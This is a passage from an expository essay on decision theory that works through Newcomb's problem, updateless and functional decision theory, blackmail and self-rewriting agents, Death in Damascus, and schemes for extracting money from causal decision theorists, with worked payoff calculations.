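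A gambler who doesn't know how the machines work can still find the 45% by combining what happens on the casino floor with the inspectors' results. When the inspectors sent people to machine 2, half of them would have gone there anyway and won 15% of the time. The other half wanted machine 1 and won at some unknown rate q. Since the overall rate was 30%,

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × q = 30%,

and q is 45%. With more than two machines this subtraction no longer works. Bareinboim and colleagues then suggest interrupting agents just before they act, recording what they were about to do, and randomising separately within each group.

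They also simulated players who had to learn the odds over 1,000 plays. A standard learning method that ignored intentions won about 150 fewer times than someone who could see both the drink and the lights, or 30% of the time instead of 45%. The same method came within 11 wins when it kept separate records for each intention, and within one win when it also started with the data from the casino floor.

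In a second version of the casino, EDT and CDT disagree, and both are wrong. Gamblers who choose freely win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, so EDT, which conditions on the act, favours machine 1. When inspectors assign people at random, they win 35% of the time on machine 1 and 37.5% on machine 2, so CDT, which intervenes on the act, favours machine 2. But gamblers drawn to machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those drawn to machine 2 would win 30% on machine 1. A gambler who always switches away from the machine they are drawn to wins 45% of the time, more than they would by always playing the same machine.

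Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the best rule of this kind never does worse than the best plain intervention. An agent that may take its intention into account may also ignore it, so it keeps every option it had and gains new ones. When the assignment is ignorable, intentions carry no information about the potential outcomes, so the new options do no better than the old ones.

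A rule that treats the agent's own inclination as evidence still favours taking both boxes. An agent about to take one box expects $990,000 from one box and $991,000 from both. An agent about to take both expects $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from both. Each should therefore take both boxes. The agent's intention is excellent evidence about whether the money is there, but it changes the expected value of both options by the same amount.

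An agent who plans to feel drawn to one box and then switch to both at the last moment, as the successful gambler does, would average $991,000 against a predictor who forecasts first inclinations. The predictor in Newcomb's problem instead forecasts the agent's final choice. If every agent follows the rule, they all take both boxes, and a predictor who is still right 99% of the time leaves the opaque box empty for 99% of them. The agents then average $11,000, whatever they felt drawn to beforehand.

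The casino's machines respond to drink and lights, neither of which depends on whether the gambler acts on an inclination. The proof that the rule never does worse relies on the same independence, because it holds everything else that determines the payoffs fixed while the agent's rule changes. If the machines instead predicted the gambler's final choice and lowered the odds on that machine, switching would no longer help.

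It is also not entirely clear what counts as the intention. Suppose a gambler feels drawn to machine 1, remembers the rule and decides on machine 2. She now intends to play machine 2, and if she applied the rule again it would send her back to machine 1. She can stop after one step because the 45% came from people who hadn't heard of the rule. Her first impulse resembles theirs, so she can use their results to interpret it. Her revised plan came from the rule, and the data include no plans formed that way. But a program may deliberate only by applying the rule, in which case it has no first impulse to compare with anyone else's.

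### Choosing a decision theory for everyone

In the casino, intentions were useful because the average over all gamblers hid differences between them. Sjölander takes this much further. CDT tells agents to maximise an average over the population, and he asks why an agent should care about an average. In his framework an agent is one setting ε of the error terms, so he proposes personal decision theory, under which each agent maximises its own utility as far as it can tell:

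A := argmax_a E[U(a, ε) | ε; m].

As before, m is the agent's model of its situation. If the model is correct, there is nothing to average over, so the expectation is what this agent would get from act a.

Suppose smoking would make 70% of people better off and the other 30% worse off, and each person gets a utility of 1 from their better option and 0 from the other. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and average utility is 0.7. If everyone follows personal decision theory with a correct model, each person chooses their better option, and the average is 1.

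To compare theories fairly, Sjölander imagines an official who can decide, perhaps through education, which decision theory the whole population follows. Let D be an agent's decision theory, and let U(d) be what the agent would get if D were d. The best theory is the one with the highest E[U(d)]. He makes two assumptions:

1. Whichever theory agents follow, the part of their model which that theory uses is correct.
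2. A decision theory affects utility only through the act it leads to, so U(a, d) = U(a).

Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has every agent do the same thing. EDT is one such theory, because EDT agents with correct models all calculate the same averages and so act alike. Personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory. This is because the second assumption implies that an agent's utility depends only on its act, and the first implies that an agent following personal decision theory picks the act with the highest U(a, ε). No other theory can do better for any agent, so none can do better on average.

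For Newcomb's problem, Sjölander writes A=1 for taking both boxes and Y=1 for a forecast that the agent will take both. The small prize is x and the large one is z:

G := f_G(ε_G)
D := f_D(G, ε_D)
M := f_M(G, D, ε_M)
Y := f_Y(G, D, ε_Y)
A := f_A(D, M, G, ε_A)
U := xA + z(1 − Y)

M is the variable whose value is the agent's model m. G covers whatever else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. As in the usual graph, neither the act nor the forecast appears in the equation for the other. But D appears in the equation for Y, because following a particular decision theory may show in an agent's eye movements, body language or brain activity, and the predictor may detect this.

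The equation for Y does not include A, so U(a) = xa + z(1 − Y), and each individual agent would gain x by taking both boxes. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend doing so, while EDT still recommends taking one box when the predictor is 99% accurate and the prizes are the usual ones.

The arrow from D to Y breaks the second assumption. A decision theory can now make an agent richer or poorer through the forecast, without going through the act, and the proof that personal decision theory is best no longer works. We have to calculate what each theory would earn:

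E[U(CDT)] = x + z × (1 − P(Y(CDT)=1))
E[U(EDT)] = z × (1 − P(Y(EDT)=1)).

Let Δ = P(Y(CDT)=1) − P(Y(EDT)=1). This is how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if the official taught everyone CDT instead of EDT. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E[U(CDT)] − E[U(EDT)] = x − zΔ.

So teaching CDT is better only if Δ is less than x/z, or 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor would stay 99% accurate whatever the official did, Δ is 0.98, and EDT comes out ahead by $979,000. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT is ahead by $1,000. An effect of just 0.002 is enough to put EDT ahead by $1,000. (Personal decision theory does exactly as well as CDT here, provided that the predictor finds its followers equally easy to read.)

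The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't include Δ. A predictor can be right about 99% of people because their education shaped both their decision theory and the forecast. Such a predictor would start making mistakes if the official changed people's theories without changing their education. One-boxers in this population would be much richer than two-boxers, but converting people to one-boxing would lose them money, much as quitting smoking in the smoking lesion problem gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer. If a predictor with the same record instead examined how people reason, converting them would be very profitable. To know which case they are in, agents need to know how the predictor works as well as how often it has been right.

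A theory that tells agents to randomise sometimes does better than one that always recommends one-boxing or one that always recommends two-boxing. Sjölander lets a theory recommend two-boxing with probability p and supposes that the predictor expects two-boxing with probability q(p), so the average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)). For example, if the predictor always forecast the more likely act and assumed one-boxing in a tie, agents who tossed a fair coin would find the box full every time and collect $1,000,500 on average. Pure one-boxers would collect $1,000,000, and pure two-boxers $1,000.

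### What a correct personal model contains

The assumption about correct models is hard to satisfy in Newcomb's problem. Under personal decision theory, the agent must know exactly what it would get from each act, so it must know whether the box is full. The statement of the problem rules this out. The equations also rule it out, unless chance plays no part in the forecast, because the forecast depends on the error term ε_Y and the agent's model receives no information about ε_Y.

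This matters little in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can see that both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the opaque box contains. It matters more in the smoking example, where the better act differs from person to person and depends on facts about their bodies that they cannot learn. The optimality theorem shows that nobody can beat an agent who knows precisely how each option would turn out, but this gives little guidance to an agent who is uncertain.

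A fully correct model would also cover the agent's own act, since an agent that knew all of ε could predict what it would do. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) holds that, under the laws of probability, an agent with such perfect knowledge of its decision cannot reason counterfactually about it.

Potential outcomes avoid this problem as the structural model of the $5 and $10 bills did, because U(a, ε) has a value even for acts that this ε never leads to. But the problem does count against Sjölander's argument that causal and evidential utility do not differ for a single agent, since consistency guarantees the same result whether the agent chooses an act or has it imposed. Consistency guarantees this only for the act the agent actually performs. For any other act, evidential utility is an expectation conditional on an event that this agent's ε makes impossible,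 so it is again 0/0.

If an agent is defined as a setting of ε, "if I had done otherwise" can refer to a change in her act or in her decision theory. If we replace the equation for A and keep ε fixed, her background, her decision theory and the forecast stay the same, and U(both, ε) is $1,000 higher than U(one, ε) for every agent. If we instead replace the equation for D and keep ε fixed, the forecast can change. For an agent whose forecast follows her decision theory, U(EDT, ε) is $999,000 higher than U(CDT, ε). Both comparisons are between potential outcomes for the same person, and Rubin's definition doesn't settle whether the "treatment" she is choosing is an act or a way of deciding.

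## Should a predicted agent intervene on its act or on its policy?

An agent facing the boxes can imagine acting differently or having a different rule for choosing acts. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw graphs in which the agent can intervene on either its act or its rule.

### Adding the policy to the graph

In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has one extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other direct causes. The mechanism acts as a structural equation, but it is also a variable with its own causes and effects. The mechanism for a prediction is the predictor's method, and the mechanism for a decision is the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make.

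The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has a predisposition that influences both the act and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues put the policy in its place:

policy → act → winnings
policy → predictor's method → prediction → winnings

An intervention on the act deletes the arrow from the policy to the act, so taking both boxes still comes out ahead. An intervention on the policy leaves the arrows from the policy in place, so it changes both the act and the prediction. A policy of taking one box is then worth $990,000, and a policy of taking both is worth $11,000. EDT gets the same figures by conditioning on the act. The policy intervention requires no backward causation, because the agent had its policy before the predictor made a forecast. An agent can therefore keep Pearl's definition of an intervention unchanged and still take one box, as long as it intervenes on its policy instead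 of its act.

### When the agent can see the million

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. The graph has an added arrow from the prediction to the act because the agent sees what the predictor did.

Suppose the agent sees a full box. Both boxes together pay $1,001,000 and the second box alone pays $1,000,000, so CDT recommends taking both. EDT now agrees, because the act is no longer evidence about contents that the agent can see. But a predictor who is right 99% of the time rarely fills the box for an agent like this. A policy for this problem has to cover a full box and an empty one, which gives four possibilities:

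| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents always take both, and average $11,000. If they could bind themselves before the prediction, they would choose the top row and average $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can win just as much without binding itself, by acting as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. Such an agent is updateless, meaning it chooses a policy without first conditioning on what it has observed.

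The agent has to compare policies, and it has to do so before taking into account what is in the box. Suppose it compares policies only after taking into account that the box is full. Every policy of taking one box when it is full then pays $1,000,000, and every policy of taking both pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both, just as it would if it compared acts.

### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues use these distinctions to sort decision theories. Write O for what the agent observes and Π for its policy. Two theories choose an act given the observation:

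EDT: E[U | A=a, O=o]
CDT: E[U | do(A=a), O=o]

Each has an updateless version that chooses a policy and ignores the observation:

updateless EDT: E[U | Π=π]
updateless CDT: E[U | do(Π=π)]

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, uses the same formula as updateless CDT, but in a graph whose arrows also represent logical connections, such as those between two copies of a program. The sixth theory, updateful FDT, uses CDT's formula in the same kind of graph. It treats choosing an act as settling the policy behind the act, and therefore the prediction.

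| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box |
| FDT | One box | One box |

(The verdicts for the transparent case assume that the agent sees a full box.) Updateless CDT takes one box in both problems even though its graph contains only physical causes, so neither problem gives an agent a reason to give up ordinary causal graphs. Logical connections do matter when an agent plays against a copy of itself.

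An experimenter could measure the effect of a policy on winnings, which updateless CDT uses to choose a policy, by randomly assigning policies to agents and recording what they win. The predictor would have to examine the agents after the assignment, because otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of a change that the predictor had not seen.

### Predicting a contrary agent

The transparent problem needs careful wording. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, and the agent's policy is to take one box only when the million is missing. If the box is full, the agent takes both, and if it is empty, the agent takes one, so the forecast is wrong either way. No predictor can be right about this agent, let alone 99% accurate. The opposite policy is just as strange because, as *When to take one box, when to take two* notes, it makes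 the predictor right whatever the forecast.

The graph would contain a cycle, because the act would depend on the prediction and the prediction on the act. An intervention needs the equations to have exactly one solution, but they have none if the agent's policy is to do the opposite of what is predicted, and two if its policy is to do what is predicted.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham deals with this by forbidding contrary policies, which is an odd restriction in a theory about what agents should do. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the prediction depend on the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do on seeing a full box even if it never sees one. The contrary agent would take both boxes if it saw a full one, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent sees this, takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction was correct even though the agent took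 one box, because it was about what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

Two-boxers have as much reason as anyone to include the policy in the graph, since the problem makes no sense without it. But including it doesn't oblige anyone to intervene on it.

### Deciding early

Spohn tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. He had been a two-boxer since 1976 and accepted the usual excuse that two-boxers are poor because the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find it "self-pitying".

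His argument starts from the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading device will check your intention, and if you have it, you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink. You can see this in advance, so it seems you cannot honestly form the intention.

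Spohn thinks the answer depends on when you decide. If you leave the decision until noon, it affects only whether you drink, so you shouldn't drink. If you decide before midnight, your decision affects both the device's reading and what you do at noon, so you should decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness. Having decided, in his sense, includes not reopening the question at noon.

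He draws this in what he calls a reflexive decision graph, which has one variable for the decision and another for the act. For Newcomb's problem the graph is

decision → act → winnings
decision → prediction → winnings.

If this is right, a causal decision theorist should decide on one box, because the decision causes the million to be there.

An ordinary decision graph leaves out the decision, but the act and the prediction are still correlated, so an arrow has to represent the correlation. If the arrow followed the order of events, it would run from the prediction to the act, and intervening on the act would delete it. Spohn draws it from the act to the prediction, so the intervention leaves it in place. For him, the arrow represents their common cause in the decision, not an effect of the act on the past. If the decision's side effect, here the prediction, had come after the act, the arrow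 would have run from the act to it anyway, and he sees no reason why timing alone should change the advice.

Spohn's model still recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. But suppose the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, whether or not you smoked. Then you should avoid having the desire, and so not smoke. For Spohn, the decision to take both boxes is like this harmful desire. Ellery Eells had instead proposed that some earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction, which makes Newcomb's problem like the ordinary smoking lesion and leads to two-boxing.

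In Spohn's graph, the decision must come before the prediction, but people in Newcomb's problem may start thinking about the boxes only afterwards. Spohn suggests that by deliberating they discover that they were committed all along, just as your answer to whether polar bears live in Africa was settled long ago, even if you had never asked yourself the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion, as Spohn himself did after decades of two-boxing. His suggestion is more plausible for a program whose code already determined what it would decide.

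### Where to intervene

One can classify decision theories by where they intervene. CDT intervenes on the act, Spohn's theory on the decision, and updateless CDT on the policy. FDT intervenes on the output of a computation, wherever that computation runs. In most problems these theories give the same advice, because nothing the agent cares about depends on its policy or decision except through the act. Their advice differs when something else responds to the decision, as the toxin scientist does, or to the policy, as Newcomb's predictor may.

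A pluralist could hold that taking both boxes is the rational act, that taking one box is the rational policy, and that no further fact settles whether the act or the policy matters more. This view is coherent, but the agent still has to take either one box or both, and the view doesn't determine which.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

Soares and Fallenstein argue that CDT itself recommends a change of policy, but only up to a certain time. In their example, a CDT program is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

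Before the copying, the program can rewrite itself to cooperate. This changes both future players and raises its payoff from 1 to 2, so CDT recommends it. Suppose the program misses this chance, but each copy can rewrite itself after the copying. Rewriting one copy has no effect on the other, so CDT recommends against it. The program's goals are the same at both times, but CDT counts fewer things as effects of its choice after the copying.

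A CDT agent that can rewrite itself today would adopt whichever policy has the best effects as judged from today. It would then take one box against predictors who examine it after the rewrite, but both boxes against any who examined it earlier.

Two blackmail cases show why the date matters. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has read an agent's code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless CDT agent compares policies. Paying costs $100 million, while refusing costs nothing because the researcher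 never releases the virus on an agent that would refuse.

In Retro Blackmail, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtains its original code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and predicts from the original code how the agent will use it. The agent would benefit from being the kind that rewrites itself to refuse to pay. But a CDT agent reasons that the prediction comes from the old code, which nothing it does now can change. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and committing to refuse would only raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

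Updateless CDT also pays the blackmailer. In its graph, the agent's present policy and the researcher's model of the agent both come from the original code, so intervening on the present policy doesn't change the model. The advice to intervene on the policy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which policy and when. Soares and Fallenstein want the agent to vary the output of its algorithm everywhere at once, including in the researcher's calculations, but a physical intervention on one machine cannot do that.

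### The best policy and the best act

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of this. CDT evaluates whatever options the agent has, so it recommends that the agent rewrite itself when that is an option with good effects. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT also recommends building agents that refuse blackmail. But once the virus is out, refusing costs $50 million more than paying, so CDT recommends paying. On this view, which policy is best to have and which act is best to perform are different questions, and it is consistent to say that a rational agent would sometimes arrange to act irrationally later.

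The usual objection to two-boxing, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", is that one-boxers end up richer than the supposedly more rational two-boxers. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this does not vindicate EDT, because its success does not generalise. In Transparent Newcomb, for example, EDT agents take both boxes and usually find no million.

Soares and Fallenstein have a more expensive example. An investing program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then writes to ask for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. On average,

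a program that pays loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
a program that refuses loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

Anyone who judges theories by riches should therefore prefer an updateless theory to EDT.

### Predictors that could exist

The statistician Radford Neal, in *When to take one box, when to take two*, replies to the retort by asking how a predictor could actually work. He describes one that sorts people into categories, using facts such as education, height or brain volume, and knows how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a group where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a group where 55% do. For 1,000 people that means:

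| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Box is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 760 | 13.9% |
| Group 2 | 110 | 90 | 100% |

The predictor always fills the box for group 2 and fills it for a randomly chosen 13.9% of group 1. It therefore predicts correctly for about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, well above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which EDT recommends taking one box. One-boxers receive about $770,000 on average, and two-boxers about $231,000.

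But within each group the two-boxers do better. In group 2 they get $1,001,000, while the one-boxers get $1,000,000. In group 1 they average $140,000, while the one-boxers average $139,000. One-boxers are richer overall only because most of them belong to group 2, and nobody can join group 2 by taking one box.

This is a real Newcomb problem only if the agents don't know both their group and the predictor's method. An agent who knew both would know how likely her box was to be full, whatever she chose. Neal thinks people could easily be ignorant of their group if it depended on brain volume or a gene. To find out how often people take one box, the predictor would also have to deceive trial participants into believing that its accuracy was already established, and adjust the accuracy it claimed until the claim came true.

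A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close to Newcomb's problem. They told 40 people that an impressively accurate computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers. No such program existed, but 65% of the participants took one box. A simple rule based on those earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time, although that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the results.

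Intervening on the policy doesn't lead to one-boxing here either. A person's group influences both her policy and the prediction, but her policy doesn't influence the prediction. If everyone adopted a one-boxing policy, 31.1% would still find a full box and the average payoff would be $311,200, compared with $312,200 if everyone adopted a two-boxing policy. An updateless CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, while an updateless EDT agent takes one, because having a one-boxing policy is evidence of being in group 2. So the two theories can differ in a problem that somebody could set up.

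Neal also describes an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody and fills every box if most people take one. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and at first you find these equally likely. If you see yourself as typical and take one box, the probability that most people do so becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT again recommends taking one box. But either everyone finds a million dollars or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for one-boxing therefore fails in this version.

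A nearly perfect predictor is a different matter. Neal argues that it would have to simulate a person's thoughts in detail, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. You could then not tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. If you are real, taking one box loses $1,000. If you are simulated, it puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Supposing that the two are equally likely and that you care about the real person either way, the expected gain from taking one box is

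0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends one box after all.

Neal's conclusion about categories seems right. A predictor that looks at someone's height and schooling gives her no reason to change either her act or her policy. It is less clear how much this helps an embedded agent that is a program. Neal accepts that a predictor could easily copy a program on an ordinary computer and forecast its choice perfectly, but he sets that case aside because Newcomb's problem is about human beings. A predictor that reads code needn't rely on categories, and if the program is simple, it needn't simulate anything conscious. With such a predictor, the agent's policy does causally affect the prediction.

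### What each side must accept

An agent that intervenes on its act ends up poorer whenever others read its policy. Before the prediction in Transparent Newcomb, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,010 to be bound to leave the thousand behind. After the prediction, it would take the thousand if it saw a full box. A defender of CDT has to say that both choices are rational, even though agents who reason as the second choice requires almost never see the million.

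An agent that intervenes on its policy must accept acts that are plainly worse in the situation at hand. An updateless agent leaves behind $1,000 that it can see. If a blackmailer misjudges it and releases the virus anyway, the agent refuses to pay and loses $150 million instead of $100 million, even though its policy was supposed to prevent the threat. Soares and Fallenstein make this less strange by remarking that the agent acts as if it might only be part of the blackmailer's forecast. But an agent that is certain the virus is real must also refuse, or the blackmailer could count on its paying. The agent must also know that the forecast responds to its policy. When the forecast doesn't respond, as with Neal's categories, a one-boxing policy just loses $1,000.

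The two-boxer does have one advantage in Newcomb's problem, which is that its decision is stable. As the agent settles on taking both boxes, it should become more confident that the opaque one is empty, but taking both still yields $1,000 more whatever that box contains. With other prizes, the better act could depend on the forecast, and an agent that intervenes on its act would have to judge how likely each forecast was while its own deliberation kept changing those likelihoods.

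## What if the agent's forecast of its own choice changes which act looks best?

When the better act depends on the forecast, an agent can't compare interventions without a probability for each forecast. If s is the predictor's forecast, which the act cannot influence, then

E[U | do(A=a)] = Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s).

The intervention leaves P(s) alone, but the agent has to get P(s) from somewhere. If it knows that the predictor is reliable, it will base P(s) partly on what it expects itself to do. Suppose there are two acts, the predictor is right with probability R, and the agent gives probability q to choosing a. Then

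P(the forecast is a) = R × q + (1 − R) × (1 − q).

As the agent deliberates, q changes, and so does the value of each intervention, although the causal graph stays the same. With the $5 and $10 bills, replacing the equation for the act kept the agent's prediction of its own choice out of the calculation. Here that prediction still affects the calculation through the predictor.

### Death in Damascus

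In the Death in Damascus case (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, as planned. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies only if the book names the city the person is in.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) put prices on the story in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Survival is worth $1,000, staying is free and fleeing costs $1. Death made his forecast yesterday, must stick to it, and is never wrong. The probability that he is in Damascus therefore equals q, the agent's probability of staying there:

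E[U | do(stay)] = $1,000 × (1 − q)
E[U | do(flee)] = $1,000 × q − $1.

| q | do(stay) | do(flee) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $99 |

An agent that is fairly sure it will stay calculates that it should flee, and vice versa. Yet everyone who stays gets nothing, and everyone who flees loses $1. Even if Death is fallible, an agent that is certain where it is going will calculate that the other city is better whenever Death's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

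The philosopher Isaac Levi held that agents shouldn't assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce replied that they may, although CDT's formula doesn't require it. Levi's ban wouldn't help much here, because the agent still needs a probability that Death is in Damascus, and when Death is infallible, that probability equals q.

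### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, building on work by Skyrms, treat the agent's first calculation as information to use in deliberating, not as its final decision. Suppose the agent begins 90% sure that it will stay. It calculates $100 for staying and $899 for fleeing, and since it expects to do what looks best, it becomes less sure that it will stay. It then thinks Death is less likely to be in Damascus, which lowers the value of fleeing below $899. The agent keeps recalculating and adjusting, and if it never jumps straight to certainty, it can settle at q = 0.5005, where neither act looks better.

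The agent still has to choose a city. Joyce permits either one, while Arntzenius, as Levinstein and Soares read him, thinks that at that point CDT can only tell the agent what to believe. Levinstein and Soares object that Joyce's agent will sometimes pay $1 to flee to Aleppo even though it is sure to die there and could have died in Damascus without paying.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a different test. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes, but neither city does. J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett therefore measure how far each option falls short, by supposing that the agent has chosen it and subtracting the value of the alternative:

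staying: $0 − $999 = −$999
fleeing: −$1 − $1,000 = −$1,001.

Staying comes closer to being ratifiable, and it seems to be the right answer because it saves a dollar. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Spencer's objection that this measure sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other, given the information that taking it provides.

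### Tossing a coin

If the agent can toss a coin that Death can't foresee, it has an even chance of surviving. The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses a case of Ahmed's in which the agent can buy such a coin for a small fee. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the coin costs $1 and travel is free. Whatever the probability that Death is in Damascus, the values of staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. Tossing the coin is worth $499, which is the average of those two values minus the $1 price. On the versions of CDT that Joyce and Arntzenius defend, the agent therefore shouldn't buy the coin, even though people who buy it receive $499 on average and people who don't buy it receive nothing.

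Tossing a coin doesn't help the agent if the predictor can foresee how it will land. Levinstein and Soares call such a coin pseudo-random, because the agent can't detect a pattern in it but Death can. Many programs have this problem, since they calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value that a predictor might also know. A predictor might even punish randomising, as in a case by Spencer and Ian Wells.

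### A forecast that fails to match

Levinstein and Soares blame the instability on the counterfactual that CDT uses. By CDT's standards, an agent that dies in Damascus can truly say that it would have lived if it had fled. But this supposes that Death would have waited in the wrong city, when Death always predicts the agent's choice correctly. They call this "cold comfort". In their own theory, FDT, the agent supposes a different output from the procedure that determines both its act and the forecast. Staying is then worth $0 and fleeing −$1, whatever the agent expects to do, so it stays. If offered the unpredictable coin for $1, the agent pays for it.

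They use another case, Death on Olympus, to argue that no standard version of CDT can escape the problem. The agent can go to Aleppo or Damascus for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. After the fee, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
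|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column both cities beat Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But agents who go to a city always get nothing, while those who climb always get $500. This should trouble anyone undecided about CDT. A committed two-boxer has already accepted the same dominance argument in Newcomb's problem, and will say the climber could have had $1,000.

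The diagnosis also doesn't cover every unstable case. In Murder Lesion, an agent can shoot at a despot, which is worth 10 if it hits and −30 if it misses. Out of every hundred people, twenty have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Sixteen of those twenty shoot, and they all miss. Of the other eighty, eight shoot, and they all hit. An agent that is sure it will shoot should put its chance of having the lesion at 16/24, which makes shooting worth −16.7. If it is sure it won't shoot, that chance is 4/76, and shooting is worth 7.9. The instability is the same as before, but there is no forecast for the act to match.

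Levinstein and Soares reply that the story doesn't specify how the lesion interferes with people's reasoning. In one version they consider, the lesion affects which people shoot automatically, without consulting their decision theory. The theory's advice then matters only to people who are free to follow it. Their chance of having the lesion is 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and they should shoot. This version removes the instability, but it does so by specifying that the decision isn't evidence about the lesion, much as Sjölander did for smokers who strictly follow a decision theory.

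### A sale the buyer could refuse

The man in Damascus was in trouble whatever he did. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an offer that a CDT agent could simply decline. A seller has two boxes and charges $1 for either. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer finds money in his box only if she was wrong, so on average he makes

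0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

A CDT agent instead uses its probabilities for what the seller has already done. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂
P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁.

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them must therefore be one half or more, and that box looks better than buying nothing by at least

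0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

The buyer can't avoid this problem by changing his mind. If he is sure he will buy box 1, that box looks worth −$0.25, but box 2 looks worth at least $1.25. If he is sure he will buy neither, each box looks worth at least $1.25. So CDT always recommends buying a box, and as soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. He could have kept his dollar, so he can't defend his choice as a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can, by saying that he got as much as he could given that the box was empty.

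The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

### Replies for the buyer

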